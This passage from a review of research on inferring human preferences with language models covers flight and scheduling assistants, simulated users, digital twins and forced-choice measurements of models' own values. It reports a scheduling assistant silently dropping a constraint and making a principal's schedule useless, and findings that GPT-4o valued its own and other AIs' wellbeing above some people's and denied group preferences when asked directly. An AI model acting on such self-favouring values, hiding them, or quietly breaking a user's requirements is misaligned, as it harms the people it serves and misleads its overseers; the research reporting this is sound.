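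To predict when a weighted sum would work, Jovine and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top option was one the person had ranked. This happened about a third of the time for a professor flying from Ithaca to Reston, but only about 25 times in 10,000 for a student flying from Chicago to New York. Part of the reason is that the student strongly preferred to leave after 15:30 on Friday but wanted the earliest possible flight on Saturday. A single weight on departure time has to favor either later or earlier flights on both days. Strict requirements cause similar trouble. When the researchers replaced the headphone buyer's must-haves with softer preferences, the share of weight sets that put a ranked option on top rose from 5.5% to 24.4%, and LISTEN-U's choices improved.

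Jovine and colleagues tested the models without the person's paragraph, giving them only their role and the definitions of the attributes. Llama's choices generally became worse, but Gemini's showed no clear change in most settings. Gemini may have been choosing what would suit a typical buyer rather than that particular person. Jovine and colleagues also gave the paragraphs to other people, some of whom picked excellent options, but many picked something outside the writer's ranked list. There were only four such attempts per task, but they suggest that a paragraph leaves even a human reader unsure about many of the writer's preferences.

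### A flexible utility

Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, combine a model's judgments with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for tuning something when each trial is expensive. An engineer might be choosing the thickness of seven parts of a car, with a crash simulation for every design. In each round, LILO does the following:

- It picks a batch of designs and runs the trials.
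- It asks the engineer a couple of questions about the results, which the engineer answers in ordinary language.
- A language model reads all the answers so far and labels pairs of results by which one the engineer would prefer, up to 64 pairs per round.
- Code fits a utility function to the labels and uses it to choose the next batch.

The fitted utility is a Gaussian process, a flexible surface that assigns similar utilities to similar designs and gives the uncertainty at every point. Because it isn't restricted to a weighted sum, it can represent a preference for temperatures that are neither too high nor too low. LILO models the labels with Thurstone's formula, with equal noise on both options, which allows for wrong labels. In one set of tests, the labels were right 85% of the time in the first round and more than 90% later. Asking the model for a utility between 0 and 1 instead of a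 comparison gave worse results.

The tests covered ten problems, including car design, room climate and neural network design. Llama 3.3 70B did the labelling. It also simulated the person, in a separate role whose prompt described the true utility function. In the early rounds, LILO found better designs than a program given two correct comparisons per round, and even than one given two exact utilities per round. Its lead shrank over time, and in runs of 16 rounds the other methods sometimes overtook it. Methods in which the language model chose the designs itself often started well but improved little.

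Words can beat exact utilities because a sentence can describe the whole function, not just its value at one point. Some of the simulated people were unusually informative. In one problem, the utility was the distance from an ideal result, and the first message gave the coordinates of that ideal. After four rounds, LILO had reached a utility of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the program that received exact utilities. Someone who can give those coordinates has little need of preference elicitation. The room climate problems started more realistically, with a message saying only that the person wanted to be comfortable.

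LISTEN-U and LILO each fit one utility function to many judgments, but Ford and colleagues found large, persistent conflicts among such judgments in six models.

### Optimizing through conversation

LISTEN takes one paragraph from the person and asks them nothing further. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) measured how much is lost by not going back to the person. The task was to assign each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times, which makes 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played 436 parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden utility that depended on one school's start time, how evenly students were spread across the day, and how much the current schedule changed. Each talked with eight versions of the assistant, for 3,488 conversations in total.

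The best assistant running on GPT-4.1 found a schedule with the highest possible utility in 16.7% of cases when the simulated person sent one message and the assistant replied once. Telling the person to share everything at the start raised this to 26.3%, and a full conversation raised it to 65.1%. The person often mentioned a preference only after seeing a schedule that violated it. For example, someone might ask for a later start and object to crowding only once the new schedule caused it.

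The design of the assistant also mattered. The table shows four versions running on GPT-4.1.

| Assistant | Best schedule found | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| Same approach, with the problem explained in the prompt | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| Same again, with solutions converted to readable schedules | 54.8% | 6.1 |
| Four fixed tools instead of code | 65.1% | 6.5 |

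The fixed tools let the assistant set or forbid a school's start time, change the weights on the two district-wide goals, cap either goal, or undo an earlier restriction. Assistants that wrote code could make more kinds of changes, including harmful ones. In one conversation, the assistant suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the assistant removed the requirement that one school have a start time. This made the schedule useless, but the principal had no way of knowing that. With GPT-5, the best design's advantage over the general chatbot shrank from 34 to 19 percentage points (63.3% against 44.7%).

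The 65.1% probably overstates what real people would achieve. The simulated people had a tool to check whether a schedule was the best possible for them, while a real parent can tell whether a schedule is acceptable but not whether one of the other 59,048 would be better. The researchers also scored the best schedule that came up at any point in the conversation.

### Utility and search value

A program with a utility function may still need many steps to reach a good outcome. To book a flight, it has to open a site, enter dates, filter the results and pay. Many systems guide the search for these steps with a second kind of score, a search value. A utility rates outcomes by how much the person wants them, while a search value rates an intermediate step by how likely it is to lead to a given goal. The traveller has no wish to be on a page of flight listings, but that page has a high search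 value because the booking is two clicks away.

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, train a model to estimate search values without telling it which attempts succeeded. Their method, Self-Taught Lookahead, tries several actions from a web page, has the model score the pages they lead to, and sets the current page's new value to

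V(page) = γ × max V(next page),

where γ is a discount for being a step further away. The model then learns to predict this value, along with the best action and its result. It can learn, for instance, whether an X button closes a pop-up or abandons the whole purchase. The test was WebShop, a simulated store in which a program must buy an item that matches a short description. With GPT-3.5 Turbo proposing actions and Llama 3.1 8B scoring them, success rose from 26.4% to 36.6% after training on about 1,500 examples. Human experts reached 59.6%.

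In *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) train similar scoring models, called critics, for hard technical questions. At each point, the system uses one critic to choose whether to reason further, write a search query or retrieve a document, and other critics to choose among several attempts at that step. The critics learn from simulated continuations checked against known answers. With GPT-4o writing the solutions, the system solved 17.59% of a set of programming olympiad problems, up from 10.10%, and its accuracy on theorem-based mathematics questions rose from 39.81% to 53.40%.

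In both systems, the goal comes from outside. The store's instructions describe the item to buy, and the olympiad's tests define a correct program. Better search values help a system reach the goal but provide no evidence about whether the person wants it. They also go out of date when the goal changes. If the traveller decides she cares more about sleep than money, the "sort by price" button loses most of its search value, even though the website is the same. Mendes and Ritter also describe their model as estimating the "utility" of a state, which hides the distinction between search value and what a person wants.

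### How choosing the best estimate magnifies error

Self-Taught Lookahead sets a page's value to the maximum of several uncertain estimates, and DeLLMa and LISTEN-U pick the option with the highest estimate. The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose ten flights are equally good, and the program's estimate of each one's utility has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program picks the flight with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest positive error. On average, that error is

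∫ 10 x φ(x) Φ(x)^9 dx ≈ 1.54,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and the integral runs over all x. The program therefore expects the chosen flight to be 1.54 better than it is. With two flights the figure is 0.56, with 100 it is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. The problem also grows with the length of a plan. If a trip involves three separate choices among ten equally good options, and the program adds up the winning estimates, the trip will look about 4.6 better than it is. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

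When the options are equally good, the traveller loses nothing, though the flight turns out worse than the program predicted. She can be harmed when a well-understood option competes with poorly understood ones. Suppose the program has the correct utility for her usual flight, 0. An unfamiliar overnight coach has a true utility of −0.5, and the program's estimate of it has an error with standard deviation 1. The program will rate the coach above the flight 31% of the time. If there are ten such coaches with independent errors, it will rate at least one above the flight 97.5% of the time and put her on a coach, so the wider search makes her worse off.

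The errors in a fitted utility are rarely independent. If LISTEN-U puts too much weight on price, it overrates every cheap flight, and the code picks one of the cheapest. A long list is then likely to include a flight that is extremely cheap but terrible in other ways.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to keep track of uncertainty and correct the estimates before choosing. If true utilities in a group of options have mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the best estimate for an option is

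m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (raw estimate − m).

This pulls unreliable estimates towards the average. For the ten coaches, m is −0.5 and τ² is 0, since they are all equally bad, so every corrected estimate is −0.5 and the program books the flight. But the correction works only if these numbers are right. If τ² were set to 1, the coach with the highest estimate would still get a corrected estimate of −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.27 on average, and the program would usually book it instead of the flight.

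LILO's Gaussian process does something similar and learns the amount of noise from the labels. Like GUIDE's stopping test, it cannot detect a mistake that the language model makes consistently, and asking the same model again doesn't help.

A program that keeps the uncertainty must also decide how to use it. Bayesian optimization often seeks out uncertain options because a trial might reveal something good. One of the rules that Kobalczyk and colleagues tested adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate, whereas the cautious score m − k · s subtracts it. Exploring makes sense if a bad trial only uses up one simulation, but the program should be more cautious if a bad trial means the traveller spends a night on a coach.

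Another remedy is to defer to the person. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes one model trained to apply a supplied utility consistently across eight equivalent wordings of a problem, and another trained to recognize when a utility needed for the decision is missing and to withhold action. If the traveller had never said how bad it would be to miss her meeting, the second model would leave the choice of flight open, whereas DeLLMa would have the model guess. Withholding action doesn't help when the utility is present but wrong.

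Deferring also takes the person's time. The most successful school-scheduling assistant needed about 6.5 turns per conversation, and 8.5 with people who spoke vaguely and could tell only whether a schedule was the best possible. People can also correct only what they are able to notice, as the principal's case shows. A program could instead show the traveller its top three flights with their real prices and times. She would then make the final choice herself, but if the same error had put all three on the list, she would have no good option.

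The program can also optimize less. With ten equally good flights, choosing at random from the top three reduces the average overestimate from 1.54 to 1.07. But if the estimates are accurate and the flights' true utilities vary with a standard deviation of 1, the flight chosen this way is worse than the best one by an average of 0.47. The fixed tools in the school-scheduling study instead limit optimization by restricting what the assistant can change. They prevented it from dropping a school from the schedule, but it also couldn't record a parent's mild preference for 8:40, because it could only require or forbid a start time.

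## How well the inferred preferences match real people

A language model played the user in the tests of GUIDE, BED-LLM, LILO and the school-scheduling assistants. Whether the same methods would learn what real people want depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them.

### Simulated users as a test

In the usual version of this test, researchers write a utility function, often a weighted sum of a few features, and put it in the prompt of a model that plays the user. The system being tested sees only that model's answers. Because the researchers know the hidden function, they can compute the regret of every recommendation exactly. Drossman and colleagues chose this design because a study with human decision-makers would be slow and expensive, and because other researchers can rerun the same simulated users to compare two assistants.

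A test like this can show that a method recovers a utility function when its assumptions hold, but not that people have a utility function of that form. The real traveller might refuse to leave before 7:00 unless she is visiting her mother. A simulated traveller made of weights on price and departure time has no such rule, so a program that learns only weights could score perfectly in the simulation and still book the real traveller on the wrong flight.

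Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, tested the weighted sum on people. Each participant answered about 40 questions comparing hypothetical results of transplant policies, and could explain their choices in their own words. The results differed on goals such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. Language models that received both the answers and the explanations predicted choices no more accurately than the fitted weights did. This is decent evidence for a weighted sum over a few broad goals, although some rule that neither approach found might fit better. The paper also reports that an optimized transplant policy reached 95% of the best possible score, against 66% for current US policy. But the score is the learned utility itself, so these figures add no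 evidence that the utility is right.

A simulated user must also answer the way a person would. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked with four chat models and ranked them. GPT-4o then played the same people, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and how AI should behave. Across the group, the simulated and human scores for the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher. For individuals, GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations with the models. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings, given in the same session, agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

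Even the group result has limits. A high correlation is easy to get with only four models, and the version that read the real conversations put the top two in the wrong order. Simulated users may be good enough to show that one interviewing program is much better than another, but less reliable when two programs are close in quality.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but more capable models do not always simulate users more realistically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did, and outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

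### Averages and individuals

A stand-in can be accurate about a population without giving any information about the individuals in it. In this invented example, four travellers rate three flights from 0 to 10, and a stand-in gives the same three ratings on behalf of every traveller.

| | Dawn | Mid-morning | Midday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller A | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Traveller B | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Traveller C | 7 | 10 | 4 |
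| Traveller D | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Stand-in, for everyone | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The stand-in predicts every average rating exactly. It is off by 2 points out of 10 on each answer, which studies often report as 80% accuracy, and its ratings correlate with the travellers' at 0.77 across the twelve answers. But it captures none of the differences between the travellers. A program using it would book the mid-morning flight for all four, including A, who prefers dawn. If the mid-morning flight sold out, the program would book D on the dawn flight, which is D's last choice.

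In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how well language models predict individual differences in four public datasets. They subtracted each question's average human answer from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then correlated the two differences. The predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in how people deviated from the average. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. Of the 52 papers they reviewed that applied such predictions, only six compared them with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six used the average answer as a baseline.

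Some of the unexplained variance is noise, because people do not always repeat their own answers. In one of the datasets, Twin-2K-500, about 2,000 Americans answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. From these repeats, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, which is the most any predictor could explain. GPT-4.1-mini, with each participant's other survey answers in its prompt, explained 5.3%, or about 9% of that maximum. Most of the variance it missed therefore reflected something lasting about the person.

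### Choosing between lives

The gap between knowing people in general and knowing one person also appears in a study of much weightier choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 short life stories covering work, family, hobbies and death. They randomly varied details such as household income and age at death, then showed people pairs of stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before the human results were public, so it could not have memorized them.

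Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person roughly 66% of the time when it answered directly (a correlation of 0.33) and roughly 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time.

GPT-5.4 predicts a person's choices better than another person does because its answers are less noisy and closer to the majority's. The researchers estimate that people answer as if at random 30% of the time, and that without this noise they would split 80 to 20 on an average pair. Under the same statistical model, GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% after reasoning, though both estimates are imprecise. Always identifying it would raise the correlation only to about 0.39, so predicting better than that would require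 knowing about the individual. Someone who knew a person's true preference in every pair would match that person's choices about 85% of the time. People match their own earlier choices only 74% of the time, because both sets of answers contain noise.

Giving GPT-5.4 information about each respondent did not meaningfully improve the results. One version included the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and a second added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as risk, work and longevity.

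The trade-offs matched people's less closely than the choices did. Relative to income, GPT-5.4's direct answers put about 45% more weight on a long life than people did and about 30% less on hardship at work, but these differences could be due to chance. After reasoning, it put more than twice as much weight on a long life as people did, a difference too large to be chance. Reasoning therefore improved the predictions of choices but made the trade-offs less accurate, which matters because a planner relies on the trade-offs. The order of the stories also affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

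### What a starting estimate is worth

A language model that knows what people typically want could give a program a sensible belief about a person's preferences before the first question. In *Agentic-Priors* (October 2026), Arcanjo, Li and Stein measured how much such a belief helps. They describe the task and the person to a language model and ask for trade-offs in familiar units, such as how much the person would pay to save an hour of travel. They don't ask for utility weights directly because those have no natural unit, and a model can reason about money.

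Code then converts the replies into weights. For example, if the flight program's model estimates that the traveller would pay $40 to leave an hour later, and each dollar of price lowers utility by *c*, then leaving an hour later raises utility by 40*c*. Each weight becomes the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The program updates these distributions as the person makes choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options.

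The tests used seven datasets of choices by real people, with 100 test users from each. Six of the datasets came from surveys with hypothetical options, and the London dataset recorded actual trips. The table shows the percentage of choices that each starting belief predicted correctly before the program had seen any of the test user's choices. Qwen3-32B supplied the estimates. The last column shows the results for a conventional statistical model fitted to the profiles and choices of all the other users.

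| Dataset | Uninformed | Language model, task only | Language model, task and person | Fitted to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
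| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With the person's profile, the method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed belief. The two largest gains, on the two travel datasets, somewhat overstate the method's benefit because the uninformed belief did worse than guessing there. Adding the profile raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four, but only the decrease for credit cards was statistically significant.

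Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted the conventional model to surveys of increasing size to find how many people it needed to match the language model's estimate. Measured by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, it needed between about 6 and 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it needed at most about 6, except on beer, where it needed about 65. Removing the profile left the log-loss result about the same on five of the seven datasets, so most of the estimate's value came from knowing how people in general approach the task. The estimate's advantage also faded quickly. On London trips, electric cars and beer, one observed choice closed the accuracy gap between it and the uninformed belief.

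The model was also far too confident in its estimates. The researchers asked it for a plausible range around each trade-off, and had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the program learned from choices as fast as it did with the fixed spread. Asking the model eight times and using the variation among its replies also gave a belief too narrow to learn from. Ranges that narrow would nearly eliminate the penalty in the cautious score m − k · s.

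The researchers tested seven other open-weight models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on three datasets, and accuracy was mostly similar. They did not test the largest commercial models.

### Simulating particular people

Richer information about a person might succeed where a short profile fails. The best-known attempt began in 2024, when Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to play each participant. It compares the simulations' answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the answers the participants gave two weeks later.

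| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Here the simulation clearly captures something about individuals. Its accuracy is about two thirds of the way from what always guessing the most common answer would achieve to the rate at which participants repeat their own answers. Much of the two-hour interview was unnecessary, since accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers deleted 80% of the transcript.

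The result did not extend to choices with money at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, the best-informed simulation was off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. This comparison is the more worrying one for a program that has to predict what someone will do. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that maximize earnings, and interviews did not correct that.

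A digital twin is a simulation built from one person's records. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 project, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. With GPT-4.1, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 with demographics alone, 0.734 with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between twins' and people's answers, computed separately for each of 164 outcomes, averaged only 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of those outcomes. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results.

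The same twins had looked much better in an earlier evaluation, where they reached 88% of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers. Ahn and colleagues explain the conflict by reconstructing that evaluation. The twins scored 89.0% of retest accuracy, but predicting the average answer for everyone scored 92.6%. Retest accuracy is a useful upper benchmark only alongside a baseline that shows how accurate predictions can be without information about the individual.

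Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, obtained a much higher correlation of 0.59 with twins of 500 people from a German household survey. They used open-weight models, and Qwen 3 gave the best correlation. Their held-back questions came from the same survey as the records, which may explain much of the difference from Peng's new studies. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within Twin-2K-500, where the language model captured far more of people's individual reactions to policy proposals than to other questions.

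More data about a person may help only when it concerns the question being predicted. In Twin-2K-500, people's stable reactions to particular questions accounted for about 8.5 times as much variance as their general tendency to give higher or lower answers. The language model recovered a tenth of the variance from these reactions, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Training on human answers made the predictions worse in both cases that Ahn and colleagues examined. In one, the predictions became almost as varied as real answers, but the variation matched the wrong people.

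## Measuring a model's own preferences by forced choice

Researchers can compare a digital twin's answers with those of the person it answers for. They have no such check when the prompt describes no one. Evidence that a model has preferences of its own then has to come from how consistent its answers are with one another, and from whether they stay the same when the question is asked differently.

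### From single letters to scores

The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025. They used 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They presented the model with two outcomes at a time, as observations about the state of the world, and asked it to answer A or B for the implied state it would prefer.

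The researchers put each question to the model 20 times, ten with the two outcomes in each order. If it picked one outcome 16 times, its preference for that outcome counted as 80%. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers sampled about 9,000 per model. The sampling program started with random pairs, fitted a first set of scores, and then concentrated on outcomes that had similar scores and few comparisons so far. The final scores came from Thurstone's formula.

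The main test used random pairs held out from the fitting. For GPT-4o, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. GPT-4o also gave its more frequent choice in an average of 90.3% of its answers to each pair. The random respondent's average was 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random answers seldom split exactly ten to ten.

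Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, the newest from late 2024, and found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the fitted scores. Preference cycles were also rarer in more capable models, and occurred in less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest ones. The models also compared lotteries, such as even odds of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes. In more capable models, a lottery's score was closer to its expected utility.

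A utility function is easier to fit well to these outcomes than to flights, because a model that has only learned what most people consider good news will always rank $500,000 above $10 and falling poverty above an asteroid strike. One commenter suggested that the results might reflect what a typical person in the training data would say. The paper's finding that more capable models have more similar utilities is compatible with this, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is a cause of the similarity.

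The growth with capability is also ambiguous, because larger models may have more definite preferences or may just answer with less noise. As evidence for the first reading, the researchers could predict the fitted scores from Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations with a simple linear formula, but hardly at all from Llama 3.2 1B's. A commenter replied that a larger model also offers more possible formulas to choose from.

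### Exchange rates between lives

The paper's most quoted results concern how a model trades off one group of people against another. For these, the outcomes included a number, such as *N* people from some country surviving a terminal illness. After giving every outcome its own score, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

The slope a_X measures how much the score rises as the number of people grows, and b_X is the score for saving one person. To find how many people from group Y are worth as much as N people from group X, set the two curves equal and solve for M:

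M = exp( [a_X ln N + b_X − b_Y] / a_Y ).

In an example with two invented countries, Northland and Southland, both curves have a slope of 0.5 against the log of the number of people saved. Saving one person scores 0.8 for Northland and 0 for Southland. Saving M Southlanders scores the same as saving one Northlander when 0.5 ln M = 0.8, so M = e^1.6, and the exchange rate is about five Southlanders to one Northlander.

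The model need not have given any single answer that dramatic. If the combined noise on two options has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.8 means the model picks one Northlander over one Southlander 79% of the time. The resulting exchange rate depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of people. In the next table, the model always picks one Northlander over one Southlander 79% of the time, and only the slope changes.

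| Slope | Picks ten Southlanders over one Southlander | Southlanders per Northlander |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 24.5 |

A large exchange rate can therefore come from the model's insensitivity to numbers as well as from a strong preference between countries. Because the formula contains an exponential, small errors in the fitted scores can also cause large errors in the rate.

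The paper reported that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It valued lives from Nigeria most, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pirate Wires, an online publication, puts the ratio between the top and the bottom at about 20 to 1. In a similar calculation using years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. Mazeika and colleagues describe these as deeply ingrained biases, and note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

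They also propose changing such utilities directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a citizens' assembly simulated by a language model, and Llama's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Because the citizens were simulated, the experiment shows only that training can change the model's answers.

### Saying what would not happen

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran some of the experiments and found that the models might not be interpreting the question as intended. In one prompt, GPT-4o-mini had to choose between one Muslim being saved from a terminal illness and receiving $30, and it gave the $30 a probability of 68%. When nostalgebraist asked for a reason, the model wrote that the money was a tangible benefit, while the other option gave too little context about the wider effects of saving a life. Nothing in the explanation suggested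 that the model understood taking the money to mean letting the person die.

Nostalgebraist concluded that the model was comparing the options as pieces of news. People recover from illnesses every day, so hearing of one more recovery changes little, whereas an unexpected $30 is a pleasant surprise. To rule out this reading, nostalgebraist rewrote each option to also say what would not happen. One option became $0 and a life saved, and the other $30 and a death. GPT-4o-mini then chose the life more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first.

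The same change to the full experiments on religion and nationality made the preferences between groups much weaker in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though the ratios did not become exactly 1 to 1. Nostalgebraist concluded that the order of some groups might hold across wordings, but that the size of the ratios did not.

Mazeika disputed the $30 example, having seen the model choose the life more than 95% of the time. When nostalgebraist tried again, some runs favored the money by about 60 to 40, and others favored the life by about 90 to 10. Mazeika added that the cash options were near the bottom of the fitted ranking, so they could hardly have distorted the rates between countries.

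Mazeika said the researchers had intended to ask about news, relative to whatever the model already assumed about the world. Making the options mutually exclusive changes the states of the world they describe, so it is not surprising that the utilities differ. Specifying that the people "would otherwise die" had barely changed the results, and Mazeika thought that wording already implied that only one group would survive.

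This defends the measurement but weakens the paper's description of it. If the question is about news, the rates do not measure the value of a life in the ordinary sense. Nostalgebraist gave malaria as an example. A Nigerian's recovery from malaria is good news, but an American's recovery also suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States. Someone who cared equally about both people could still prefer the first report. Mazeika replied that terminal illnesses occur everywhere, which makes the problem smaller in the actual experiment, though nostalgebraist had meant malaria only as an extreme case. The paper lists a version of the problem among its limitations. A model that already believes cancer has a cure may assign little utility to news of one.

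The reworded question made the options exclusive, but it also mentioned deaths. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that all seven models it tested changed their advice when the same probabilities were presented as losses instead of gains. The average shift was the same for fixed templates and conversational paraphrases, and it was larger than the variation between repeated answers to one prompt. Some of the change nostalgebraist saw may therefore come from the mention of deaths rather than from a clearer question.

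The claim that GPT-4o is selfish also seems to depend on wording. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, nostalgebraist found that years of healthy life scored much lower when they went to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)" than when they went to "you", and lower still when they went to "an AI assistant" of that kind. The model may not have read a bare "you" as referring to an AI.

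### From answers to trades

Olli Järviniemi, another commenter, objected to the statement that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader might take it to mean that GPT-4o would recommend such a sacrifice when advising on a military conflict, weight the lives that way when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many workplace deaths if it ran a company with American rather than Japanese employees. Researchers could test each reading in a simulation. The paper instead collected one-letter answers, fitted Thurstone scores to them and fitted logarithmic curves to the scores. Järviniemi thought this provided very little evidence for any of the three readings.

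A person asked such a question might reject its premise but still pick a letter because the format required one. Mazeika replied that forced choice is standard in behavioral economics, and that a random utility model correctly records such cases as indifference. The paper's defenders also argued that stated values matter in themselves, since someone who says they hate a country's people is worrying whether or not they act on it.

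Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies the word "willing". An indifferent model that responds to numbers would produce a rate of 1 to 1, so the 10-to-1 rate is at least a real pattern in the answers. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a model's actions follow the same pattern.

### Order effects and indifference

Models sometimes pick the same letter whichever option it stands for. On the pairs where each model's answers were most divided, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Critics took this as a sign that the models' preferences were weak and easily overridden by other habits.

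Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks the same letter in both orders is expressing indifference, since it cannot declare a tie. GPT-4o always chose "A" between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first, but when they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000, its choice depended on the options rather than the letter. Averaging the two orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 split, and across many models this made the fitted scores better at predicting choices between new pairs.

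Neither the better predictions nor the car example settles the argument. Averaging would improve predictions regardless of what caused the order effect. The car example is also consistent with a fixed bonus to the score of whichever option comes first, since that bonus would decide the answer only when the options are nearly equal.

A bonus of this kind preserves the ranking of two options but makes the gap between them look smaller. With a true gap of 0.8 and a bonus of 2, a model would pick the better option 99.7% of the time when it came first and 11.5% when it came second. The average is 56%, compared with 79% without the bonus. Similarly, when nostalgebraist's original answers to the $30 question are pooled across the two orders, about 66% were for the life, which looks like a mild preference, but with the reworded question the answers were nearly unanimous for the life.

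Order effects became rarer in larger models but have not disappeared. GPT-5.4's choices between life stories, for instance, depended on the order far more than people's did. Chawla and colleagues take more precautions against such effects. They replace "A" and "B" with random identifiers, shuffle the order, and use four versions of the instructions, two of which assign the model a role such as professional comedian.

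### Adding a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o with a "No preference" option, which Mazeika and colleagues had not offered. They compared the same 11 countries in every possible pair, in both directions, and repeated the procedure three times. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

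A similar pattern appears outside questions of life and death. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to questions about their preferences, these two options made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. A forced choice hides both answers. They do not mean the same thing, since "Depends" may be a sensible reply to a moral question that leaves out important details.

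*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, argues that developers train models to avoid explicit value judgments, and that making a model choose between two options gets around this training. By this argument, GPT-4o's unanimous neutrality could be a trained response, and the four-point scale could reveal an underlying preference. The paper also warns that models answer less consistently when the order is swapped or a statement is negated.

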